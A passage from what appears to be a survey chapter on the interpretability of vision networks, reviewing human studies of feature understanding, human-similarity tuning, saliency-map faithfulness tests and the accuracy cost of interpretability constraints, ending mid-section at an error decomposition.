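The ophthalmologists could learn new retinal features, but they needed training. Many researchers hope that a network closer to human perception would need less explaining, because people would already understand its features. Earlier work often treated agreement with human similarity judgments as a sign of interpretability without checking whether people understood the features, as Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) point out in *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, but several experiments have now tested this.

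### Picking the image that activates a unit

The older test shows a participant nine images that strongly activate a unit, nine that barely activate it, and two new photographs. The participant has to pick the new photograph that activates the unit more, and guessing is right 50% of the time. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used this task to compare nine networks. They chose 84 units at random from each network and had 30 people judge each unit.

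Researchers had two reasons to expect larger networks to be easier to understand. More units reduce the need for superposition, and networks trained on more images tend to make decisions more like people's. But when the examples were photographs, participants got about 80% of answers right for every network, and no newer network beat GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). Neither a network's ImageNet accuracy, which ranged from roughly 60% to 85%, nor its alignment with human decisions predicted how well people understood its units from photographs.

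Adversarial training helped in one condition, where the examples were synthetic images made by feature visualization. Participants in that condition did substantially better with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than with an ordinary one. This may be because its images contained less of the usual fine noise, rather than because its features were more meaningful. For both networks, photographs still helped participants much more than synthetic images did.

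The 80% score also depends on easy questions. Zimmermann and colleagues had used the photographs in the collection that activated each unit most and least. When they repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of activation, scores fell sharply. With synthetic examples, they fell almost to 50%. Participants had learned much less about how a unit usually behaves than about what activates it most and least.

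A more basic flaw is that people can pass the test without understanding the unit. If the weakly activating examples and one of the new photographs both show corn, a participant can rule out that photograph and pick the other. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues measured how much this helps by replacing the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking (25,000th out of 50,000), which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants still chose correctly 60% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

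These unequal head starts make the original scores hard to compare. Zimmermann and colleagues reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Subtracting the head starts leaves 23 and 27 points, which Colin and colleagues present as a reversal of the ranking. But ResNet-50 had only 40 points left to gain above its head start, and the transformer had 47. Participants gained about 57% of the available points in both cases. The control therefore casts doubt on the original ranking but doesn't show that the transformer should rank higher.

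### Neurons or directions

Comparisons between networks also depend on which units people see. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared neurons with directions found in the same layers by a method related to sparse autoencoders. The study recruited 481 participants and tested 80 neurons, each with a matching direction, from each of two ImageNet classifiers. The second and third experiments made the weakly activating examples harder to rule out by choosing ones that showed the same kinds of object as the strongly activating examples.

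| Network | Correct with neurons | Correct with directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People understood the directions better than the neurons in both networks, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. They found ResNet-50 significantly easier to understand than VGG16 when shown directions, but not when shown neurons. Ranking networks by their neurons alone may therefore reflect how much each network mixes its features together.

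These results count somewhat against Cammarata's view that neurons are already clean, although people still interpreted the neurons far better than chance. Both networks are also old designs that lack the architectural changes Cammarata made to InceptionV1.

ResNet-50 is the more accurate of the two classifiers, at 76% against 72%, so accuracy and interpretability can increase together. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) similarly found that smaller and less accurate convolutional networks usually have less interpretable units. It used computed measures of interpretability, which had correlations above 0.74 with people's judgments.

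### Clicking on a feature and describing it

In the newer tasks, participants click on a feature in a new photograph or describe it in words, so they cannot answer by ruling out a second image.

Colin and colleagues score a click by its position in the new photograph's heatmap. Let p be the share of pixels with activation no higher than at the clicked spot, and let m be the same share for a spot of average activation. The score is

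0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m) if p ≥ m, and 0.5 × p/m if p < m

Suppose the average activation is higher than the activation at 60% of the pixels, so m = 0.6. A click where activation is higher than at 90% of the pixels scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3/0.4 = 0.875, and a click where it is higher than at only 30% scores 0.25. A click at average activation always scores 0.5, regardless of how much of the photograph the feature covers. Colin and colleagues multiply these scores by 100 and report the median for each network.

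To score a description, they use CLIP, a network that places pictures and sentences in a shared space. They crop each of the nine example images around its peak activation and average the crops' similarity to the description. A description written for a different feature scores about 0.19, and actual scores run from about 0.13 to 0.35.

As with prototypes, people and the network can pick out the same parts of an image for different reasons. Suppose a feature detects a grain in dogs' fur that people can't see. A participant who thinks it detects shaggy fur will still click in the right place, and "shaggy fur" will still match the cut-out pictures. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that similarity between a sentence and an image can't establish whether the sentence captures the feature. So although a low score is good evidence that people don't understand a feature, a high score is weaker evidence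 that they do.

### Tuning one network on human judgments

The most direct test compares a network before and after training on human judgments. Colin, Oliver and Serre did this with DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled photographs. They compared the original with a copy that other researchers had fine-tuned on NIGHTS, a collection of fine-grained human similarity judgments about sets of three images. They also included DINOv3, a successor whose training explicitly encourages features that cover small areas of the image.

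They chose one photograph from each of 559 broad ImageNet categories. For each network, they took the three features that contributed most to a simple classifier's prediction on each photograph, which gave 1,677 click trials per network. They recruited 162 people and analysed the responses of the 119 who passed their checks.

| Network | Click score | Agreement with NIGHTS judgments | ImageNet accuracy |
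|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 71.2 | 86.8% | 84% |
| DINOv3 | 78.1 | 87.8% | 83.9% |
| DINOv2 tuned on NIGHTS | 86.8 | 95.5% | 77% |

Tuning raised the click score by 15.6 points and lowered accuracy by seven. The tuned network's click score was significantly higher than those of DINOv2 and DINOv3. Colin, Oliver and Serre describe interpretability as rising with alignment across all three networks, but DINOv2 and DINOv3 differed by only one point in agreement, and the difference between their click scores was not significant.

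The tuned network's features also covered smaller areas and depended less on the surrounding scene, and the synthetic images that activated them were visually poorer. Some of the gain in understanding may therefore have come from simpler features. If a feature that detects an eye replaces one that combines an animal with its habitat, people will find the new feature more easily, but the network may have lost something it needed to classify the animal. Colin, Oliver and Serre suggest that the smaller areas could explain the drop in accuracy.

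The result is good evidence that this tuning made DINOv2's features easier to locate. It is much weaker evidence that the human information in the judgments was responsible, because the experiment had no version of DINOv2 tuned on anything else. A useful control would be a copy tuned on the same images with the judgments shuffled, which would keep the training similar but remove the human information. If that copy also scored in the eighties, the benefit would have come from fine-tuning in general. Colin, Oliver and Serre also acknowledge that they tested only one family of networks, one kind of human judgment, and one definition of interpretability.

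### Comparing six networks

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues ran both tasks on six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. ViT-S and ViT-B learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, networks that engineers adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with text. ViT-S is smaller than the other five, so ViT-B is the fairer comparison for the foundation models.

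*Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) gives the accuracy and similarity scores for the same networks. The fine-grained scores again come from NIGHTS, and the coarse ones from THINGS, a collection of odd-one-out judgments about everyday objects. Guessing would give 33% on either.

| Network | Click score | Description score | ImageNet accuracy | Fine similarity | Coarse similarity |
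|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 78.9% | 83.9% | 50.6% |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 78.2% | 85.2% | 47.5% |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 78.2% | 83.5% | 50.7% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 83.9% | 87.8% | 43.3% |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 80.0% | 85.1% | 40.8% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 84.0% | 86.8% | 41.9% |

ViT-B scored significantly higher than every foundation model on both tasks. Colin and colleagues say foundation models are consistently less interpretable than supervised ones, but the click scores are only weak evidence of this for ViT-S, which beat CLIP and DINOv3 by less than a point.

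Participants' confidence was a poor measure of how well they understood a model's features. They were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features, averaging 3.68 on a five-point scale, although DINOv2 ranked last on clicks and second to last on descriptions.

ViT-B kept its lead in several checks, though not always by as much. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B's advantage over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and DINOv3 and CLIP both overtook ViT-S. They also trained a second sparse autoencoder for each network from a different random starting point. Only about half of CLIP's features reappeared, compared with 84% of DINOv2's, but counting only the features that reappeared changed no network's click score by more than 3.3 points. On descriptions, ViT-B ranked first and SigLIP last among the five networks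 of equal size with all seven scoring models.

Automated measures rank the same kinds of network differently. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained three types of sparse autoencoder on a ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP, using three image collections. The monosemanticity score ranked the ViT first in all nine combinations of autoencoder type and image collection. Another measure ranked it last in six of the nine. For that measure, a language model described each feature from captions of image patches, then tried to predict the feature's activations from the description.

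The human results agree with the monosemanticity score. They deserve more weight than either measure, because captions discard visual detail and Chiaburu and colleagues checked the caption-based measure against people on only two features. But human tests are still rare. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) notes that most evaluations of vision autoencoders rely on selected examples and structural properties such as sparsity.

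The choice of photographs and features may also have favoured the supervised networks. Every photograph came from ImageNet, and Colin and colleagues selected the features that mattered most for ImageNet labels. A network trained on labelled photographs may devote more of its features to distinct, nameable objects. A foundation model is used for many other tasks, and the features it uses for those might be easier or harder to understand than the ones participants saw.

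### What went with higher scores

Colin and colleagues then looked for properties that went with higher scores across the six networks. One of these was locality, meaning how far a feature's activation is confined to a small part of the image. They measured it from each heatmap x with n pixels as

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂)/(√n − 1)

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the pixel values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If a feature is equally active at k pixels and silent elsewhere, the ratio of the two is √k. On a 100-pixel heatmap, a feature active at four pixels has a locality of (10 − 2)/9, or about 0.89, and one active at 49 pixels has a locality of 0.33.

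| Property of the network | Correlation with click score | Correlation with description score |
|---|---|---|
| Locality | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Coarse similarity (THINGS) | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Coarse similarity (second dataset) | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Fine similarity (NIGHTS) | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| Fine similarity (second dataset) | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Use of the same image regions as people | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 |
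| Accuracy at outlining objects in scenes | −0.54 | −0.77 |
| Accuracy at grouping parts of one object | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Only the correlations with locality and with the THINGS judgments were statistically significant. Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability depends on how a representation organises things into broad categories, and hardly at all on whether it matches human perception of fine detail or whether the model uses the parts of an image that people look at. They also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to capability, so a model can be interpretable without being less accurate.

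### How much six networks can establish

The paper reports these figures as Spearman correlations, which compare only the order of the networks. For six networks without ties, a Spearman correlation equals 1 − D/35, where D is the sum of the squared differences between each network's two ranks. D is even, so the highest possible values are 1, 0.943, 0.886 and 0.829, none of which rounds to the reported 0.91, 0.99 or 0.84.

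The figures are in fact Pearson correlations, which measure how closely the scores themselves follow a straight line. Applying Pearson's formula to the six networks' scores gives the published values of −0.48 for ImageNet accuracy, −0.41 for NIGHTS and 0.84 for THINGS. The shorter paper by Colin, Oliver and Serre reports the same values as r, the usual symbol for Pearson's coefficient.

The mislabelling matters because the Pearson and rank correlations support different conclusions. The true rank correlations with the click score are 0.77 for coarse similarity and −0.75 for ImageNet accuracy, and neither is significant with six networks. By rank, the evidence that coarse similarity helps is about as strong as the evidence that accuracy hurts. Pearson correlations are a legitimate choice, but with only six networks, a single one can change them a lot. For example, leaving out DINOv3 changes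 the Pearson correlation between accuracy and click score from −0.48 to −0.71.

The claim that there is no trade-off is therefore too strong. With six networks, a standard 95% confidence interval around the correlation of −0.48 runs from about −0.93 to 0.54, a range that includes both a severe trade-off and a moderate benefit. Four of the six correlations with capability in the table are also clearly negative. But accuracy alone does not determine how well people understand a network. DINOv2 and DINOv3 have almost identical accuracy, yet DINOv3 scored nearly nine points higher on clicks.

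The positive findings have a similar problem. Colin and colleagues report at least 24 correlations, counting those in the appendices, and about one in 20 would pass the usual test of significance by chance. Five passed, more than chance would normally produce, but the tests overlap too much to treat as independent. Only the correlation between locality and description scores passes a stricter threshold of about 0.002, which is the usual 0.05 divided by 24. Colin and colleagues also warn that locality and coarse similarity may rise and fall together, in which case six networks are too few to separate their effects.

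### Why fine similarity seemed to help in one study only

NIGHTS judgments seem to have helped in the tuning experiment, but agreement with them did not predict click scores across the six networks. These results are compatible, partly because the six networks have similar agreement with NIGHTS, from 83.5% to 87.8%, while the tuned DINOv2 reached 95.5%. A comparison among the six could easily miss an effect that appears at much higher agreement.

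Tuning may instead have helped people because it made DINOv2's features visibly more local, with the closer match to human judgments as a side effect. DINOv3's results are consistent with this, since its training encouraged local features without using human judgments, and it scored higher than DINOv2 in both studies. Tuning on fine judgments might also have improved coarse similarity, but Colin, Oliver and Serre reported only fine similarity for the tuned network.

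A network can do well without this tuning. ViT-B's click score of 86.0 is almost the same as the tuned DINOv2's 86.8, and its ImageNet accuracy is slightly higher, even though it agrees with the NIGHTS judgments less than every other model except CLIP. People did guide ViT-B in another way, by choosing the categories in its training labels. Learning those categories may have given it features that people recognise, and its high coarse similarity is consistent with this.

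Locality may not fully explain how well people understand features. Zimmermann and colleagues compared units within networks whose activation had a clear peak with units whose activation was spread out, and found no reliable difference in how well people understood them. Their study used neurons and the two-image task, which doesn't require people to locate a feature, so it doesn't directly contradict the later result. But it suggests that locality may help people find a feature more than it helps them recognise what the feature is.

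The way Colin and colleagues measured locality could also have created part of the correlation. They used the same heatmap method to measure locality and to mark the correct place to click, and they scored descriptions against image crops taken around the heatmap's peak. A small crop can miss much of a spread-out feature, which would lower the score of an accurate description. The cropping problem is less serious than it sounds, because both supervised networks still scored higher than all four foundation models when descriptions were scored against whole images.

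If locality is what matters, that weakens the case for human alignment as the route to interpretability, because engineers can reward a network for keeping its features local without collecting human judgments. Researchers could test this by tuning one copy of DINOv2 on human judgments and another for locality alone, then comparing how well people understand the two models at equal accuracy.

### The dimensions behind similarity judgments

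In *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) compared people with VGG-16, an ordinary ImageNet classifier. They used 4.7 million human odd-one-out choices about pictures of 1,854 objects and simulated 20 million such choices for the network. For any three pictures, they paired the two with the most similar activations in the network's second-to-last layer and counted the third as the odd one out.

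They fitted the same kind of model to both sets of choices. The model describes each picture with one non-negative number per dimension and predicts that pictures with high values on the same dimensions belong together. It needed 68 dimensions for people's choices and 70 for the network's. Two raters who did not know which dimensions came from people then judged whether each reflected one concept, several concepts or nothing they could interpret, and a third rater settled disagreements.

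The raters found fewer interpretable dimensions in each of five networks, including VGG-16 and CLIP, than in people. Dimensions that the raters could not interpret accounted for 8.02% of the variance for VGG-16 and 3.83% for people. Human dimensions were mostly about meaning, such as whether something is food. The networks relied more on visual properties such as roundness or greenness, or on mixtures of appearance and meaning.

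This supports the link between coarse similarity and understanding, but the difference is small in absolute terms. The raters could interpret dimensions carrying about 92% of the variance in an ordinary classifier not trained on similarity judgments. Even the dimensions derived from human choices were not all interpretable, which gives a rough idea of how interpretable a network that agreed perfectly with these judgments could be. A rater may also find "green" as easy to understand as "food", so an emphasis on visual properties doesn't by itself make a network hard to understand.

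Some network dimensions that looked interpretable were also less consistent than their labels suggested. Mahner and colleagues matched each human dimension with the network dimension that correlated with it most, then looked for pictures where the two disagreed. One pair appeared to represent animals. The human dimension was consistently high for animals, while the network dimension was very low for some animals and high for cages and wire mesh.

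## Whether an explanation that looks right shows what the model relies on

The misleading animal dimension and people's misplaced confidence about DINOv2's features are reasons not to judge an explanation by how it looks. Researchers have therefore developed other tests of faithfulness, and some popular explanations have done badly on them.

### From gradients to saliency maps

A saliency map is a heatmap that scores each pixel by its supposed importance to a prediction. The simplest kind uses gradients. If S(x) is a network's score for "dog" on image x, the map gives pixel value i the score

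|∂S/∂xᵢ|

which measures how quickly the dog score changes as that value changes. If raising the value by 0.01 raises the dog score by 0.03, the gradient is 3. Software can compute the gradients for all 150,528 values in a single pass backwards through the network.

For ordinary networks, these maps are usually speckled and hard to read, so researchers developed variants. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image. Guided Backpropagation sets negative values to zero on the way back through each layer. Grad-CAM takes gradients at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels, and highlights broad regions. Many of these variants produce clearer maps, but the maps are not necessarily more accurate.

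### Randomising the weights

If a saliency map shows what a network has learned, it should change when the network's trained weights are replaced with random ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, randomizing the weights layer by layer from the output back. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation's maps barely did, and they still showed a clear outline of the bird in the photograph after every layer had been randomized. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar images.

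Two other methods had mixed results. One multiplies the gradient by the image, and the other, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. After randomisation, the signs of their scores no longer matched the original map, but the bird remained visible because both methods multiply by the image. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken these maps for explanations of a trained network.

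*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the test's result depends on the task. When an image contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object in a trained network and produced a visibly different map for a network with random weights. A photograph with one central object is a weaker test, since a method that traces edges will outline the object whatever the weights are.

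Passing the randomisation test isn't strong evidence of faithfulness either. According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), maps made of pure noise score well because they change completely every time. So the test can identify some methods that ignore the network, but it shouldn't be used to rank the rest.

### Removing pixels and retraining

When an erasure test deletes the highlighted pixels, the network may fail only because it was never trained on pictures damaged in that way. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the useful information had survived.

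The remove-and-retrain test (ROAR) deletes the pixels that a saliency map scores highest from every training and test image, then trains a new network on what is left. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better map. Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients all did worse than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine maps from noisy copies of each image, did much better.

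However, ROAR partly measures the shape of the deleted area. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of deleting pixels from bird photographs that ignore the network entirely:

| Share deleted | Accuracy after deleting scattered pixels | Accuracy after deleting one random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

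Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a new network can fill in scattered gaps but not a large hole. Song and colleagues blurred finished saliency maps. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the score on ROAD, a later variant, in 78 of 81. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best methods tended to delete whole objects, so some of those methods' success may come from the shape of their maps.

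Retraining also changes what the test measures. Suppose a skin-cancer classifier relies entirely on the ruler, and a faithful map highlights the ruler. After researchers delete the ruler, a new network can learn from the mole instead, and accuracy may hardly fall. ROAR then gives the faithful map a poor score because it measures how much information the deleted pixels held about the label, which may not be the information the original network used.

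### Planting a known feature

To avoid this problem, researchers can build a dataset in which they know what the network has to use. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) randomly labelled photographs of two similar bird species, then added an artefact, such as a watermark or a change of brightness, to every picture with one of the labels. The birds no longer predicted the label, so the 70 of 100 networks that exceeded 95% test accuracy must have used the artefact.

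A faithful map for these networks should put nearly all its importance inside the altered area. None of the five methods did so consistently. When the area covered 40% of the picture, the best method, SHAP, put 69% of its importance there on average, compared with 40% for a random map. The methods were also better at detecting a watermark than its absence, although a missing watermark was an equally good reason for the opposite label.

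*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained a network on images with predictive objects at the centre and the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the objects at the centre. An attribution map that correctly left them out would have looked wrong to anyone who assumed that the network used every planted object. Zhang and colleagues therefore set a network's weights by hand so that it counted pixels of each colour, which told them exactly what it used. Popular attribution methods disagreed with one another even on this network. When the researchers also made it respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as trained networks often do with unfamiliar inputs, deletion tests became unreliable.

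### Why robust networks produce clearer pictures

Adversarially trained networks have gradients that people find much easier to recognise, which researchers call perceptually aligned gradients. On a photograph of a dog, the gradient tends to follow the dog rather than scatter across the picture. Real photographs occupy a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel arrangements, and most random changes to a photograph move it off that surface. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, trace these gradients to the difference between changes that keep a photograph on the manifold and changes that move it off.

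Suppose an image has only two numbers, and the second is 0 in every real photograph. A classifier computes

S(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The weight w₂ never affects the classifier's accuracy on photographs, so ordinary training might leave it at 5 while w₁ is 1. The gradient is then (1, 5), and the map mostly highlights a number that doesn't affect predictions on real photographs. One form of robust training adds a penalty on the size of the gradient, here λ(w₁² + w₂²). Reducing w₂ lowers this penalty without changing accuracy on photographs, whereas reducing w₁ also weakens the classifier's response to a useful number. Training therefore drives w₂ to zero, and the gradient then points in a direction in which real photographs vary.

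Srinivas and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained on CIFAR-10. Moderate robust training made the networks less sensitive to changes off the manifold but barely affected their sensitivity to changes along it. The networks' gradients also came to resemble those of an image generator, which point towards more typical images. With much stronger robust training, both the resemblance and the networks' accuracy fell. The researchers measured the resemblance with an automated measure of visual similarity, so they did not test whether people understood the gradients.

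The same account explains why robust networks give better feature visualisations. If each step along the gradient makes the picture a little more like a real object, the steps together produce something recognisable. With an ordinary network, many steps add patterns that no photograph contains.

The speckle in an ordinary network's gradient map accurately shows what would change the score. But if much of it reflects changes that never occur in photographs, it does not show that the network uses inhuman features to classify them. The features that Ilyas and colleagues isolated, by contrast, do predict labels on real photographs. A gradient map can mix these features with changes that never occur in photographs, and someone looking at it can't tell which speckles matter for classification.

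### More faithful or only more plausible

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) compared ordinary and robust networks on images where the part that determines the label is known. Each image consists of two squares, one above the other. One square contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label. The other contains a fixed pattern of lines unrelated to the label. The digit is on top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest.

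Both kinds of network classified 99.99% of test images correctly. Blanking out the line pattern left almost every prediction unchanged, which confirmed that the networks were using the digit. A faithful map should therefore highlight only the digit. The robust networks' gradients did, but the ordinary networks' also highlighted the line pattern.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the ordinary networks' maps were highlighting places where the digit appears in other images. They made a second dataset with the digit always on top, and the maps then highlighted only the digit. They call the effect feature leakage, which is unrelated to leakage in concept models.

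A simplified version of their data shows how this can happen. Each image is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, which gives the label, and the other nine are 0. For example, the third number might be +1. An ordinary classifier might simply add the first five numbers. A robust one might ignore any value between −0.5 and 0.5, double the amount by which any other value falls outside that range, and then add the results.

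| | Adds all five numbers | Ignores small values |
|---|---|---|
| Output for the image | 1 | 1 |
| Output after an adversary lowers every number by 0.35 | −0.75 | 0.3 |
| Gradient for the first five numbers | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 |

Both classifiers label every unmodified image correctly. The adversary defeats the first by making five small changes that add up. It fails against the second because four of the changes are too small to reach the threshold, and the third number, now 0.65, still exceeds it by 0.15. The threshold that makes the second classifier robust also removes the four empty positions from its gradient. These two classifiers are invented, but Shah and colleagues trained real networks on the same data and found the same contrast in their gradients.

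In this case, the robust classifier's map is both more readable and more faithful to what produced the answer. The first classifier's gradient also correctly shows that changing any of the five numbers would change its output. A map's faithfulness therefore depends on whether it is meant to show what the network responded to in this image or what it would respond to if the image changed.

The evidence from photographs supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Shah and colleagues trained new networks on only the pixels that the original network's map scored highest, and others on only the pixels it scored lowest. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the lowest-scoring pixels gave better accuracy when fewer than 40% of the pixels were kept. For robust networks, the highest-scoring pixels generally gave better accuracy, and the advantage grew with the strength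 of adversarial training. But this test retrains the network, as ROAR does, so it shows that a robust network's map highlights pixels that are informative about the label, not that the network used them. The test with planted digits doesn't have this weakness, though it uses a much easier task than classifying photographs.

As a further check, Srinivas and colleagues placed an irrelevant letter "A" beside handwritten digits. Ordinary networks were already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for robust networks. Unlike the letter, a ruler that predicts cancer in the training photographs would count as part of the signal.

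### Feature visualisations that mislead

Unlike a saliency map, a feature visualisation is supposed to show what a unit detects in general. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations show almost anything. In one altered InceptionV1, every unit in the last layer had a misleading visualisation, but accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they made the visualisations of all 512 units in a layer nearly identical with no loss of accuracy. An auditor who relied on such visualisations could approve a network that behaves quite differently from what they show.

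Few people would deliberately manipulate their own network, so the team also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. If a visualisation of "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. The team measured the similarity of activations on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Visualisations scored close to 0 through about the first two-thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third.

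Geirhos and colleagues also proved that looking at a unit's strongest response can't guarantee an understanding of the rest of its behaviour. Take two units that each receive two numbers between 0 and 1:

u(x) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and v(x) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

Both functions reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so their visualisations are identical. But at (1, 0) the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. Although the proof rules out a guarantee, visualisations may still be useful, and the team recommends them for exploring a network, together with real photographs that activate the same units.

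Some guarantee is still possible if a unit's activation can change only slowly as the image changes, because its maximum then gives some information about its activation on nearby images. Robust training encourages this slow change, which is a better reason to trust a network's visualisations than their appearance. Repeating the cat comparison on an adversarially trained network would test this directly, by showing whether its synthetic cats activate the same units as real ones from the early layers onward.

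Newer methods use a second model to check the pictures they generate. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) generated pictures whose internal representations in Gemma 3, a model that reads text and images, were similar to those of chosen words. When told that a picture showed an animal, GPT-5 correctly identified more than half the animals generated from the first layer. Without a hint about the category, it reliably recognised only animals. This is good evidence that the representation of a word contains visual information about it. But the method is designed to avoid patterns that exploit quirks of Gemma, and those quirks are part of how Gemma works. The method is therefore open to the older objection that visual priors hide features the model uses.

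### Faithfulness benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Recent benchmarks mostly test saliency maps for vision transformers, and they still rely heavily on deletion. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) divides each image into 196 patches and blanks them out one at a time, starting with either the least or the most important. The score is

faithfulness = AUC(least important first) − AUC(most important first)

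where AUC is the area under the curve that tracks the network's performance as patches disappear. A good map should let the network keep working for a long time in the first case and fail quickly in the second. On ImageNet, the paper's own method, BiCAM, scored 0.382, ahead of an existing method called AGCAM at 0.369 and a simple method based on attention at 0.269. BiCAM's lead over AGCAM came entirely from identifying patches that the network could do without. When the most important patches went first, AGCAM's choices did slightly more damage, with an area of 0.161 against 0.165.

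A good score on such tests may show only that a map has found the object. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) scored several maps on the network they were meant to explain, along with a map from a separate network. The separate network's map beat a random map on every measure and every dataset. Two networks that classify the same objects may well use some of the same regions, so beating a random map is weak evidence that an explanation describes a particular network.

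*Learn to Rank* (2026) uses a wider set of tests on a vision transformer, including deletion, its reverse (adding pixels to a blank image) and ROAD. It also checks how well maps match the outlines of objects. This check measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because a network can recognise a boat from the water around it, and a faithful map would then highlight the water.

The tests also measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes several definitions of faithfulness that are not equivalent. Under one, a map is faithful if its scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for a baseline, such as a blank picture. Some methods are designed to guarantee this, so they always pass. Papers that name different methods as "most faithful" may therefore not contradict one another.

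### Where this leaves the dispute

Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, found that saliency maps helped real users spot biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones. Fel considered two possible reasons for this, that the networks need to reason more like people or that maps of which parts of the input affect a network's output reveal too little.

The planted-digit results favour the first explanation and so support Ilyas and colleagues. Changing how the network was trained made a simple gradient map both readable and correct. SmoothGrad cannot achieve this by tidying the map of an unchanged network. But the benefit of the training change may not require much human alignment. Srinivas and colleagues attribute it to making a network insensitive to changes that don't occur in photographs, and a penalty on gradient size can achieve that without any data on human judgments.

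Ordinary gradients often explain a network poorly when its features haven't been aligned with human concepts, but these results don't rule out a faithful explanation by another method. They are therefore weaker evidence for aligning the features than they seem. Methods that intervene on internal features may do better, although their descriptions also need testing.

The risk is greatest when a network is trained directly on what its explanations should look like. Fel trained networks to imitate human explanations, and Srinivas and colleagues cite work in which training for perceptually aligned gradients also made networks more robust, so such training can change both how a network behaves and how its maps look. But Geirhos and colleagues' altered networks show that the way an explanation looks need not reflect how the network behaves. The randomly labelled birds would make a good test, because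 a network could classify those pictures accurately only by using the watermark. If a network trained to have human-like maps classified them accurately while its map still highlighted the bird's head, the training would have made the explanation plausible but false.

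## What human-aligned constraints cost in accuracy

Training a network to produce human-like maps, resist small perturbations or predict from named concepts restricts the features it can use. Breiman would expect this restriction to discard useful information, while Rudin would expect to find an understandable model that is just as accurate. Both can be right, but about different problems. A restriction can improve the classifier that engineers get from a limited number of images, though it can't improve on the most accurate classifier possible in principle. It may not reduce accuracy at all if many classifiers are about equally accurate and one of them satisfies the restriction.

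### Restricting what a learner may choose

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, make these claims precise without defining interpretability. They assume only that someone has sorted the available classifiers into interpretable ones and others without using the training data. The interpretable ones might be decision trees below a certain depth, or networks whose heatmaps a group of people finds sensible. The learner then picks the interpretable classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the training images.

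The chance that this classifier mislabels a new image has two parts:

error = approximation error + estimation error

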